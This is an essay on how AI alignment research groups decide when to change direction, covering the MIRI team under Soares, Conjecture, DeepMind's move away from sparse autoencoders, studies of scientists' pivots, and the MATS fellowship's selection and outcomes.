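The two men were also on the project at different times. Kwa went from full time to quarter time in March 2023, two months before Gillen arrived. Barnett, who was there throughout, describes "something of a step change" around June, when the team understood what Soares wanted and began to practise specific research methods. Gillen especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at the team's research and pointed out where it was going wrong. So Gillen may have mostly seen the project after it improved, while most of Kwa's full-time work came earlier. Barnett's verdict falls between the two. He was disappointed with the results and thought the improvement came too late, but he felt he had become much better at seeing why an alignment proposal would fail.

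Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and says it wouldn't have existed without Soares. He didn't think it was close to a formally defined problem, but it felt concrete enough to him. He adds that such a problem can depend on an intuition that one person can't pass on to others. If so, a team may drop a direction that one of its members could have continued alone.

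Soares replied after the others had finished and warned that he had only skimmed what they wrote. As he remembers it, he never set out to offer mentorship, but Hebbar asked him to mentor a few friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention, so they settled for occasional attention, and he describes the result as a "sad/grudging shot". He thinks this explains many of the arrangements that otherwise look like avoidable mistakes. He says he told Kwa that he didn't see how the side projects would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn something from them.

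This makes it harder to blame Soares for the months that Kwa spent on the two ideas, but Kwa still mistook permission for approval. A mentor can prevent this by saying separately whether a student may try an idea and whether the mentor expects it to work.

#### Gillen's toy agent

Gillen gives one example of a failed line of work that did teach him something. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal means. To see why this is hard, suppose an agent wants a room to be warm, and "warm" is one of the basic terms in its picture of the world. If it later adopts a better picture, in which the room is made of moving molecules, it has to work out what "warm" refers to in the new one.

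Gillen started with a Bayes net, a network that shows which variables depend on which others. The agent can replace one part of the network with a more detailed one and leave the rest unchanged. For instance, it could replace "the heater is on" with separate variables for the fuel, the flame and the fan, while keeping "the room is warm" as it was. He contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning in which every hypothesis is completely separate, so a goal stated within one has no obvious equivalent in another.

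The model worked to some extent. Then Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to acquire evidence. An agent that wants a warm room might benefit from looking at a thermometer first, but this one couldn't recognise that benefit. The two worked through small examples and changed the model until the agent seemed able to do this. But an agent that plans to look at a thermometer has to predict what it will decide afterwards, so the agent now needed a model of its own future planning. They patched that too and kept finding and patching further faults, but many problems remained when they stopped.

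Along the way they had discovered the reasons for some existing research, including logical induction and work on Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a later version of itself that knows more than it does. Gillen says he came to understand and respect that work much more, though none of his insights were new to other people.

This failure was more informative than Kwa's abandoned directions because the model was specific enough to fail in an identifiable way. Two people can check on paper that the model can't plan to acquire evidence, and the next version has to fix that fault without losing what already worked. Concluding that a direction is intractable doesn't help anyone decide what to try next. Gillen says that potential problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he made a tiny, very concrete version and tried to patch it. Making that version was his main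 bottleneck, because it had to be simple enough to work through by hand and still capture the intuition he cared about.

The team gained a skill and perhaps a sharper question from the toy agent, which are both signs of durable progress. But nobody outside the team used the work, and the only record of the dead end is a few paragraphs in a conversation. The team left even less of a record of another abandoned effort. In a comment on the dialogue, Kwa said they tried early on to list all the ways an agent's reasoning about itself could go wrong, then gradually moved to concrete models. A reader agreed that the move might have been right but wanted the list for his own work. Kwa said he didn't have an explicit one.

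#### Leaving a problem because it is hard

After the project, Kwa looked for work with better feedback loops, mainly in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks). Raemon, who helped run the dialogue, worried that people who find alignment theory hopeless drift towards ordinary machine learning because progress is easier there, even when it does little for safety. Kwa answered that some problems are too hard for now and that it isn't crazy to try another approach.

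Both can be right, but a group that leaves a problem for this reason should check whether the new problem is relevant to its goal. If it isn't, the group has changed its goal and should decide whether it wants that change.

### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture, the company that hosted Refine, started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. That November, it wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on the alignment problem (Conjecture, 2022).

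Conjecture, unlike the MIRI team, thought it had stayed with some projects for too long. Its interpretability researchers had proposed that the basic units of a neural network might be geometric regions called polytopes rather than single neurons. They then spent too much time polishing the paper, and nobody could say how to use the idea to understand a network better. Another project produced "Simulators", a popular post about how to think of language models like GPT. More experienced alignment researchers, who already had their own ways of thinking about these models, didn't find it helpful. Conjecture regretted spending months on a single main output when it could have run short projects aimed at specific disagreements between researchers.

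Conjecture polished its research partly for funders, and it admits that it also feared embarrassment. It spent a few months making the research easy for funders to understand, which slowed the work down. It later decided that it had overestimated how much this helped it raise money.

The group responded mainly by replacing "deep dives" with much shorter cycles of trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. It also narrowed its efforts to one unifying agenda, because it lacked the resources for a wide range of bets. It reported that its interpretability team had "learned more in the last 2 months than the first 6".

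If that is true, the team was learning more than three times as fast as before. But several things had changed besides the length of the cycles. The company had built its own software for running large models, and the researchers had gained six months of experience. Most of the new results were also still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't judge them, and short cycles may feel more productive simply because they end more often.

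One reader of Conjecture's post objected that progress in alignment has usually come from people who thought about a problem for a long time, and asked how the company would choose what to do in each two-week sprint. Shorter cycles help most when two weeks of work can produce an answer. Gillen's toy agent might have suited them, because each version could be checked for visible faults. A question like "what is a goal?" would take longer, and a team that restarted it every two weeks might never get past the obvious ideas.

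### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had much better evidence when it moved away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025. At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or "latent", will match a concept that a person can recognise. In an earlier progress update, the team had said that its two main goals were to scale up these autoencoders and to study how they work.

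Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues couldn't check the dictionary directly. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, it should already do something that simpler methods couldn't. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and on which they expected sparse autoencoders to outperform those methods.

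They chose to detect whether a user's request was harmful, even when the user had disguised it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with disguises that were not in the training examples. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful sentence contains. The competing method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's activity, then adds up the weighted numbers to get a score.

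The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used one autoencoder latent couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the autoencoder loses relevant information.

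Before accepting this, the team tried to improve their autoencoders, which had not been trained on real conversations with a chat model. That might have made the comparison unfair. They retrained some from scratch on conversations and adjusted others. Both approaches helped, but adjusting the autoencoders closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders' one clear success was revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed.

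Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Three other groups had found negative results on another form of detection, removing knowledge from a model, and steering its behaviour. The few clear successes mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. No single failure was decisive, but if the method were a big step forward, convincing cases where it beat the alternatives should have been easier to find.

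Several failures are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team thinks a method has a 50% chance of transforming its field. If the method will do so, a fair test on some task fails half the time, and if it won't, the test fails 90% of the time. One failure lowers the team's estimate to about 36%, while four independent failures lower it to about 9%. Real tests are rarely independent, since different teams may use the same flawed autoencoders, so the estimate should probably fall by less.

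The team kept the method for some uses, such as exploring mysterious failures, and said it might return to it more fully if there were a particularly important and tractable direction or significant progress on the method's main faults. It planned to work on comparing models, model organisms of deception, and models that reason at length before answering. Some outsiders drew a much broader conclusion. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, mentioned the decision at the start of its argument that the whole attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems rests on a flawed assumption. Smith and colleagues had changed their main method but still called interpreting the concepts inside language models a crucial problem.

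The team changed its goal later that year. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from trying to understand models completely to work that researchers can check on today's models, using measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals. Nanda drew on work at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model was more effective than complex methods. The earlier decision doesn't prove that the new goal is better. A measurable task may have little to do with the safety problem it represents, and a complete understanding of a model might be worth a long wait.

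### What each group knew when it switched

| Group | What it changed | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI team, 2022–23 | its questions, every few days to months, and gradually its goal | members' judgement of what was tractable and relevant, and Soares's views |
| Conjecture, 2022 | its way of working, and the range of its agenda | eight months of output that gave other researchers little new to use |
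| DeepMind, March 2025 | its main method | a scored comparison with a simple rival, and negative results from three other groups |
| DeepMind, late 2025 | its goal | experience with both approaches, and simple methods that worked on safety tasks |

DeepMind's decision was easier in some ways because its task had right answers and other teams were testing the same method. The MIRI team had neither advantage, and more care would not have let it score "understands cognition". But it could have consulted an outsider much sooner and asked Soares at the beginning what he would count as progress.

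Good evidence also takes time to collect. DeepMind's researchers had already put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders when they made this comparison. In hindsight, a comparison with a simple baseline would have been worth doing much earlier, and a small group can often do one in a few days. A group with labelled examples should train a linear probe before it builds anything more elaborate.

### Large studies of scientists who change direction

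Three cases can't show whether changing direction usually helps. Studies of published research cover far more people, although they measure success mostly by citations.

#### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. About 7% of the papers closest to an author's earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and grew over five decades.

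Researchers who change topic may differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. Some researchers changed direction after a journal retracted a paper by someone else that they had relied on, and their impact fell too. Many others moved into research on COVID-19. Papers on that subject attracted unusual attention, but they did worse when their authors had moved further from their earlier work.

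Part of the explanation may be that people lose expertise and contacts when they move. But *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who had little of either to lose. Applicants who wanted to enter a new discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though this evidence is only suggestive. The recommendation may have reassured the people choosing applicants, or the applicants who had one may have been better prepared.

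*Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict this. It compared the impact of scientists' earlier and later papers, and found that those who changed direction more were more likely to improve. But scientists whose early papers attracted few citations have more reason to change direction and more room to improve. Some of them would probably have improved without changing direction. Hill and colleagues' result is more convincing evidence of how a move affects the next paper, because they studied events that the scientists did not choose.

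#### Exploring before a run of success

Timing may matter as well. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone's most successful works come close together. The researchers judged scientists' success by citations over ten years and sorted each scientist's papers into topics.

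They then measured how widely each person's work was spread. If a fraction pᵢ of someone's n papers in a period is on topic i, the score is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

which is 0 if every paper is on the same topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. Six papers divided equally between three topics score 0.61, for example, while five on one topic and one on another score 0.25.

People explored more widely than expected before a hot streak and concentrated more than expected once it began. When scientists explored and then focused, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than in a baseline that assigned its start at random. The chance was below the baseline when they explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first.

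Scientists tended to explore in small teams and focus in larger ones. The topic they settled on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had tried. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people look back over several possibilities before they choose. That is a reason for a group to keep notes on the directions it has dropped.

The pattern doesn't prove that exploring causes success. A scientist who finds something important has a reason to stop exploring, so the discovery may cause both the focus and the streak.

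#### Funders who tolerate early failure

Whether researchers can explore depends partly on who funds them. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded people for years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles, required scientists to say in advance what they would deliver, and were harder to renew after a failure.

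HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also produced 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect this pattern from people who take more risks.

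Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". The study can't fully separate the effect of that belief from the effects of the money and prestige that come with HHMI support, or of qualities in the scientists that HHMI's selectors noticed but the study couldn't measure.

### How far these findings carry over to alignment

All of these studies count published work. If the MIRI team spent three weeks on an idea and dropped it without writing anything, that pivot would not appear in Hill's or Liu's data. The scientists who explored before a hot streak had finished papers on several topics, so they are more like a group that completes four small projects than one that abandons ten. Liu's result is therefore poor support for rapid switching, even though it favours exploration.

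Changes of direction also differ in distance. Hill and colleagues measured moves between bodies of literature. A group that switches from detecting hidden goals to asking how training produces them will cite mostly the same papers, so the penalty may barely apply. Moving from experiments on language models to the logic of self-reference is a much bigger change. The MIRI team made a change somewhat like this when it looked at older AI methods based on explicit symbols and wrote a program from scratch to solve logic problems. Kwa says he had the impression that most such efforts had failed but still doesn't know why, which someone who knew the field could probably have explained to him in an hour.

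Citations are also a worse measure of research quality in a field without shared standards. A heavily cited paper in an established field has usually helped people who agree on what the problem is, but in alignment one school of thought may cite a paper often while another considers its question meaningless. A group that moves between schools could therefore lose citations without doing worse research.

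But the most likely reasons for the penalty apply fairly well to alignment. Newcomers don't know which ideas have already failed or which mistakes are common, and they have nobody to ask. These problems are probably worse here, because much of the relevant knowledge isn't in papers. On the other hand, beginners have less expertise to lose than established scientists, and the best direction may not be in the literature yet. It seems reasonable for a new group to explore several related directions, but to require a much better reason before switching to a distant one.

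The lesson about funding only partly applies to alignment groups. HHMI gave proven scientists years to recover from a failure, whereas an alignment group often has three months and must show something at the end. Conjecture spent months polishing work for funders, which can happen when researchers expect their backers to judge them early. A programme can't easily offer five years, but it can tell participants at the start that a well-explained dead end counts as a good result, and then treat it as one when they apply for more money. HHMI still reviewed its scientists, so its example supports judging groups later and on different grounds.

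### What a useful stopping rule contains

Formal search rules tell a group when to stop if it already knows the odds and the rewards. The cases above suggest what to write down when it doesn't. For the detector project, a rule might cover these points:

- What the group would drop. If the detector fails, the group gives up reading internal activity but keeps the question of how to catch hidden goals. A member who wants to change the goal as well has to say so, and the group discusses that separately.
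- Who has to find the work relevant, and by when. By the end of the first week, the mentor and one outsider say whether they would care if the detector worked. The mentor says "I expect this to help" or "I don't, but try it", so that nobody confuses the two.
- What result would count against it. The three-week limit still applies, but the detector now has to beat a linear probe rather than a keyword search, and on new models as well as new prompts.
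- What earns a second attempt. If a member can name a specific flaw in the test, as DeepMind's researchers did with their training data, the group gets one more week to fix it. "It might work with more time" doesn't qualify.
- What to record. The group writes down the particular thing that failed, and what would make it return. For example, it might come back if somebody trained a detector on small models that also worked on much larger ones.

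A theoretical project has no linear probe to beat, but it can have a deadline for a small worked example, like Gillen's toy agent. The group might give itself two weeks to produce one that fits on a page. It would then continue as long as each version fixes a fault in the last without bringing back an old one, and stop if two versions in a row fail for the same reason. This is stricter than Gillen's own test, which is mostly how excited he still is about the research after arguing with people who disagree, or imagining what they would say. A person can stay excited about a hopeless idea for years, though his test may work for someone with good judgement.

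Each change of direction can look sensible even when the group is making no progress overall, so the group also needs a rule for judging the whole series. Kwa's advice about practice suggests one. If a group had a 50% chance of solving each problem it chose, it would fail at five in a row only about 3% of the time. A group that has dropped five directions without solving even a small problem should therefore suspect that its problems are too hard for it at present. It should choose an easier sixth, perhaps a small question that someone more experienced has already made precise.

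## Mentorship programmes in which the mentor sets the question

Many newcomers to alignment get their first research question from a mentor. The mentor also knows what a convincing answer would look like and can point out within days if the work has gone wrong. The newcomer contributes time, which experienced researchers rarely have enough of.

Suppose a mentor asks a newcomer to find out whether a detector for hidden goals still works after the models it was built on are trained further. The mentor chose this question because two colleagues need the answer. She knows that a result on one model won't convince anyone, so she asks for results on five. In the third week, she sees from a graph that the detector is only detecting prompt length. The newcomer might have taken another month to notice this, but has done 100 hours of work that the mentor had no time for.

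Much of the benefit comes from frequent meetings. If a newcomer can make a mistake on any day and only the mentor would notice it, then with weekly meetings a mistake lasts half a week on average and a week at most. With five-week gaps, like those between Nate Soares's visits to his team at MIRI, the average rises to two and a half weeks.

The mentor's question may still be bad. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better, so two good mentors could easily send the same newcomer in different directions. The newcomer cannot judge which of them is right.

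### How MATS works

MATS, the largest full-time fellowship in alignment, began in late 2021 and counted 527 alumni by May 2026. Its summer 2026 cohort was its biggest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and from independent research groups, and each leads or shares a "stream" with its own research agenda.

#### Selection and matching

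Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, says in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for the programme that began in early 2026. A panel of advisers rates the mentor applicants, and for winter 2024–25 MATS chose some mentors partly to keep a range of research areas.

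For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS began with a general application that included a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work then took one or two standard assessments of their coding and their research taste (their judgement about which research is worth doing). Those who got through applied to particular streams. Mentors interviewed some of them, set work tests and ranked the people they wanted, while the applicants ranked the streams. MATS used both rankings to decide who got an offer.

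It is hard to know how well this picks out good researchers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) analyses five cohorts of applications, but it has no named author and is not on MATS's own website. It uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider wouldn't normally have, so somebody with access to MATS's data probably wrote it, but it is unclear whether MATS endorses it. The site also contains careless mistakes. One page, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, concludes that alumni credit the programme with improving their connections and credentials more than their skills, although its own table puts skills first.

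If the figures are right, scores on a standard coding test helped to predict who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated them. The test may still be useful, because mentors rate only people who were admitted, and if nearly all of those can code well, the remaining differences may not matter much. Everything in the applications together accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, so selection at this level involves a lot of luck.

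#### Who chooses the project

Mentors control the question to very different degrees. MATS describes these arrangements for summer 2026:

| Stream | How a fellow gets a question |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign a direction, and the fellow decides how to pursue it |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | The mentor proposes several projects, and the fellow picks one or suggests another |
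| "Megastream", which mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere share | Dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before ranking them |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), with Abram Demski | Demski explains his current research, and he and the fellow agree on a topic by the second week |

Even in Demski's stream, which is closest to open-ended theory, a fellow should have a topic within two weeks, whereas the MIRI team was still changing its questions after most of a year. Demski can move faster because he has already discarded many of the topics a newcomer would try first.

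The megastream's week of trials is an attractive compromise because fellows can find out, before they commit to a project, that a dataset doesn't exist or that they lack the skills they would need. But someone more experienced has already judged every project on the list worth doing, which was not true of the options Aether compared in its first two weeks. Refine gave its participants no such list because it wanted them to develop unusual ideas of their own.

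#### Twelve weeks, then an extension

The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually exchange messages between meetings. MATS (2026) sets them two milestones, which have been a research plan and, at the end, a poster presentation to people from the field.

Each fellow also has a research manager, a member of staff who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and tracks deadlines. This fills a gap in ordinary apprenticeships, where a mentor may give excellent advice on an experiment without noticing that the apprentice is afraid to start writing, or has spent two weeks on something the mentor mentioned in passing. Most fellows in the spring 2024 extension found their research managers very helpful, although some junior fellows told MATS they weren't sure what to use them for.

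Fellows can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. About three quarters of fellows continue, so the extension makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

The extension matters because three months is often too short, even for a fellow who starts with a question. In spring 2024, when the extension lasted four months, nearly all the fellows who took it said they had only begun to build momentum in the main phase and were far from publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was "actually the most valuable part of MATS". A group that has to find its own question in the same three months will probably publish less than a MATS fellow.

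### What fellows went on to do

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. About 35 had jobs or internships in alignment, and another 21 said they were doing alignment research independently, together 78% of respondents.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. If none of the 85 who didn't reply were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all were, it would be 90%. Both extremes are unlikely. The true share is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

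MATS has since published several similar figures, and each covers a different set of people.

| When | Share working in the field | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | 78% | 72 of about 157 alumni |
| Late 2024, after the spring extension | 61%, full time | apparently 11 of the 18 who answered, from a cohort of 36 |
| Winter 2025–26 | about 80% | alumni, when MATS counted 446 fellows |
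| May 2026 | 80% | alumni who finished before 2025 |
| November 2026 | 75% | alumni from before 2026 |

The 2026 figures are for AI safety and security, which is broader than alignment and includes governance. The fall from 80% to 75% may be only because the newer figure includes people who finished in 2025, some of whom may still be looking for work. But MATS doesn't say how it calculated either figure, and a change in definition could also explain the fall.

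The report on the spring 2024 extension discloses more about poor outcomes than the headline figures do. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, and about 75% of them published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS says 57% had a paper at a conference, but it describes this in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole cohort, so the number of fellows could be about 15 or about 21. About five months later, 18 fellows answered follow-up questions, and three of them had no job. MATS couldn't find a clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team and had done so, though most had hoped to. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its own preparations.

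Someone outside MATS also reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety programmes, including 218 from MATS, so the results don't depend on who answers a survey. The share still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure, though the reviewer judged this quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. Roughly 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

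In the same data, 139 of the 647, more than a fifth, had done at least one other fellowship. If two programmes each count such a person as a success, a funder who adds up their reports will count that person twice. Among MATS alumni, 15 did another fellowship afterwards and 33 had done one first, so some of the skill that mentors see in MATS fellows comes from earlier programmes.

#### What would have happened without MATS

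MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different levels of confidence, and people are poor judges of how their lives would otherwise have gone. Only 8% said MATS had made a publication much better.

Kidd argues that many applicants whom MATS rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. He thinks MATS should be compared with the alternative in which a junior researcher gets a grant, moves to a city with many alignment researchers and hopes to find a mentor there. This comparison is sensible, but nobody appears to have measured how well such researchers do.

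In September 2026 MATS advertised for someone to study its results. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be", even though MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The analyst would estimate the difference that one more fellow or mentor makes, which can't be worked out from counts of successful alumni.

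The obvious way to estimate the effect of MATS is to compare the last people admitted with the first people turned away, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The poor predictive power of applications would make the comparison more useful, because it suggests that people just above and just below the cutoff are much alike.

Suppose MATS follows the 30 weakest applicants it admitted and the 30 strongest it rejected. Two years later, 20 of the admitted applicants and 14 of the rejected ones work in alignment. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 45, which includes zero. Pooling five cohorts of the same size with the same result would narrow the interval to between 9 and 31, and MATS has run enough cohorts to do this.

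Reapplication complicates the comparison. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, from the same anonymous site, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If 10 of the 30 rejected applicants in the example got in a year later, a third of the rejected group would also have attended. The analyst should keep everybody in their original group and then adjust for the overlap. Attendance would be 100% in the first group and 33% in the second, so a gap of 20 points in outcomes would come from a gap of only 67 points in attendance. If attending later helps as much as attending at once, and rejection itself has no effect, the programme's effect is 20 ÷ 0.67, or about 30 points.

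The effect could also be negative for some people. A commenter on Kidd's post who had helped with MIRI's recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the participant they most clearly affected had seemed uninterested in AI safety. That person decided to work on it, then a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at leading AI companies.

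### From careers to durable progress

The skill that gets someone a job in alignment may be one of the four signs of durable progress, but the job itself is not. In the 2024 survey, 49% of the alumni who answered a question about their job applications said the programme had increased their research or technical skills. Thomas Larsen, a member of Soares's team at MIRI, took part in MATS twice, the second time with Soares as his mentor. He says on MATS's website that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone, and that on his own he would have studied a branch of mathematics because he enjoyed it.

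Outside use is easier to count, through citations. By November 2026, MATS listed more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, an average of about 79 each. A few papers receive most of the citations, so the average is misleading. MATS also reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, is on MATS's list of its fellows' research. It was among the papers that brought sparse autoencoders into the study of language models. Several groups then built on the method, including the team at Google DeepMind that later moved away from it. Their work shows that other researchers relied on the result, which citations alone don't show. The original hope for the method may have been too optimistic, but these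 researchers tested it and found where it fell short.

The programme has been less good at passing on what earlier fellows learned. In 2024, MATS found that some new fellows had been extending the research of a former fellow they didn't know. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks. This presumably happens more often between separate groups than within one programme, where the same staff may know both projects.

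Dead ends are also awkward in a programme like this, because a fellow has about three months to produce a poster that reviewers will look at when deciding on the extension. Kidd says MATS recently accepted 75% of fellows into the extension, so the pressure may not be severe. Still, a fellow with six weeks left has a good reason to choose an experiment that is certain to produce a graph. One fellow who answered the 2024 survey complained about how much research time was lost to milestones such as the research proposal and a five-minute talk.

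### What studies of scientists found

For *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi assembled the academic family trees of nearly 40,000 scientists. These scientists had published about 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

Good mentors attract good students, so simply comparing how well their students did would exaggerate what the mentors contributed. Ma and colleagues therefore grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time, and whose students looked equally promising. Some of these mentors later won a major prize. Students who had trained with them before the prize were two to four times as likely as matched students of the other mentors to win a prize themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become one of the most cited people in their field.

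The prize itself can't have created opportunities for students who had already left. Ma and colleagues think these mentors passed on a skill in producing celebrated research that didn't show in their earlier records. But the best students may have chosen these mentors because everybody in the department could tell which professor was doing the most exciting work. The data doesn't capture that kind of knowledge.

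Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on topics of their own and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. This may be partly because talented people find it easier to leave their mentor's topics, since they have more ideas and can get their own funding. The finding is a reason to regard a mentor's first question as practice and to leave the mentor's topic at some point. It doesn't show that a newcomer should turn down the question in the first month, because the study covers whole careers in established sciences.

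In the MATS survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, but 82% said this of their peers. Mentors with little time or experience contributed least. These are only impressions, but they suggest that a small group that can't find a mentor might get some of the benefit by working in the same building as other groups.

### Whether apprentices only copy their mentors

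In a field that can't agree on its problem, sending newcomers to existing agendas might help the wrong agendas grow. Mentors choose applicants who suit their own research. Fellows then work on the mentor's question, so questions without a mentor get no fellows. They publish with the mentor and get jobs partly on the mentor's recommendation, and some later become mentors themselves. None of these steps requires anyone to ask whether the agenda was a good idea.

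Several people made versions of this complaint under Kidd's post. One of them, a MATS mentor, had looked at the posters at the end of a recent programme and thought most of the projects "shallow". The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, had written a few blog posts, and believed the internship had led to deeper thinking later. But fellows' careers benefit most from work that an employer can easily assess, even if their mentors would prefer them to think. For a recent cohort, the mentor had therefore picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing anything, but didn't yet know how it would turn out.

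An applicant with no technical background described the same problem. They wanted time to think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing, but found that most mentors wanted somebody to test a specific hypothesis.

Another critic said MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment, and had taken on many who worked on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint was about two mentors, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee researcher. A committee that included experts in their field had advised on the decision, though he conceded that choosing the committee "necessarily entails some bias". The critic also called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had encountered, and said most of the field shares the priorities they object to.

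The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Kidd accepts that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and less about whether the fellow has thought about AI strategy, but he considers this a strength. Whether he is right depends on whether the field already has enough good questions. Kidd lists at least eight agendas he thinks could absorb many more people. Someone who believes none of them addresses the central problem will see adding people to them as a waste of talent.

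#### Apollo Research and Timaeus

The best reply to the objection is that some fellows went on to start something of their own. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, of which there are more than 30. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, who both worked under Evan Hubinger in the winter 2022–23 cohort, went on to lead two of the best known, Apollo Research and Timaeus.

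Hoogland is the stronger counterexample. He was in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, but became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organise a conference on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and another on developmental interpretability, which uses that theory to study how structure forms inside a network as it trains. Developmental interpretability became Timaeus's research agenda. According to the response about founding Timaeus in the 2024 survey, something like this agenda would probably have existed anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

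Apollo Research stayed closer to Hubinger's concerns, since it is best known for testing whether AI models scheme against the people who use them. But Hobbhahn worked mostly on interpretability as a fellow, so he didn't simply continue his assigned project at Apollo. On MATS's website he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Hubinger's question plays little part in his explanation, which is that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch one another work without having to commit to anything.

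These cases show that an apprentice can leave the mentor's agenda, but not how often this happens. MATS chose the testimonials for its own website, and its count of founders includes those who started companies that sell products as well as those who started groups with a new research question. To test the objection, somebody could compare what every alumnus of the first four programmes works on now with what their mentor was working on then. The names and papers are mostly public, so this would take a few weeks at most.

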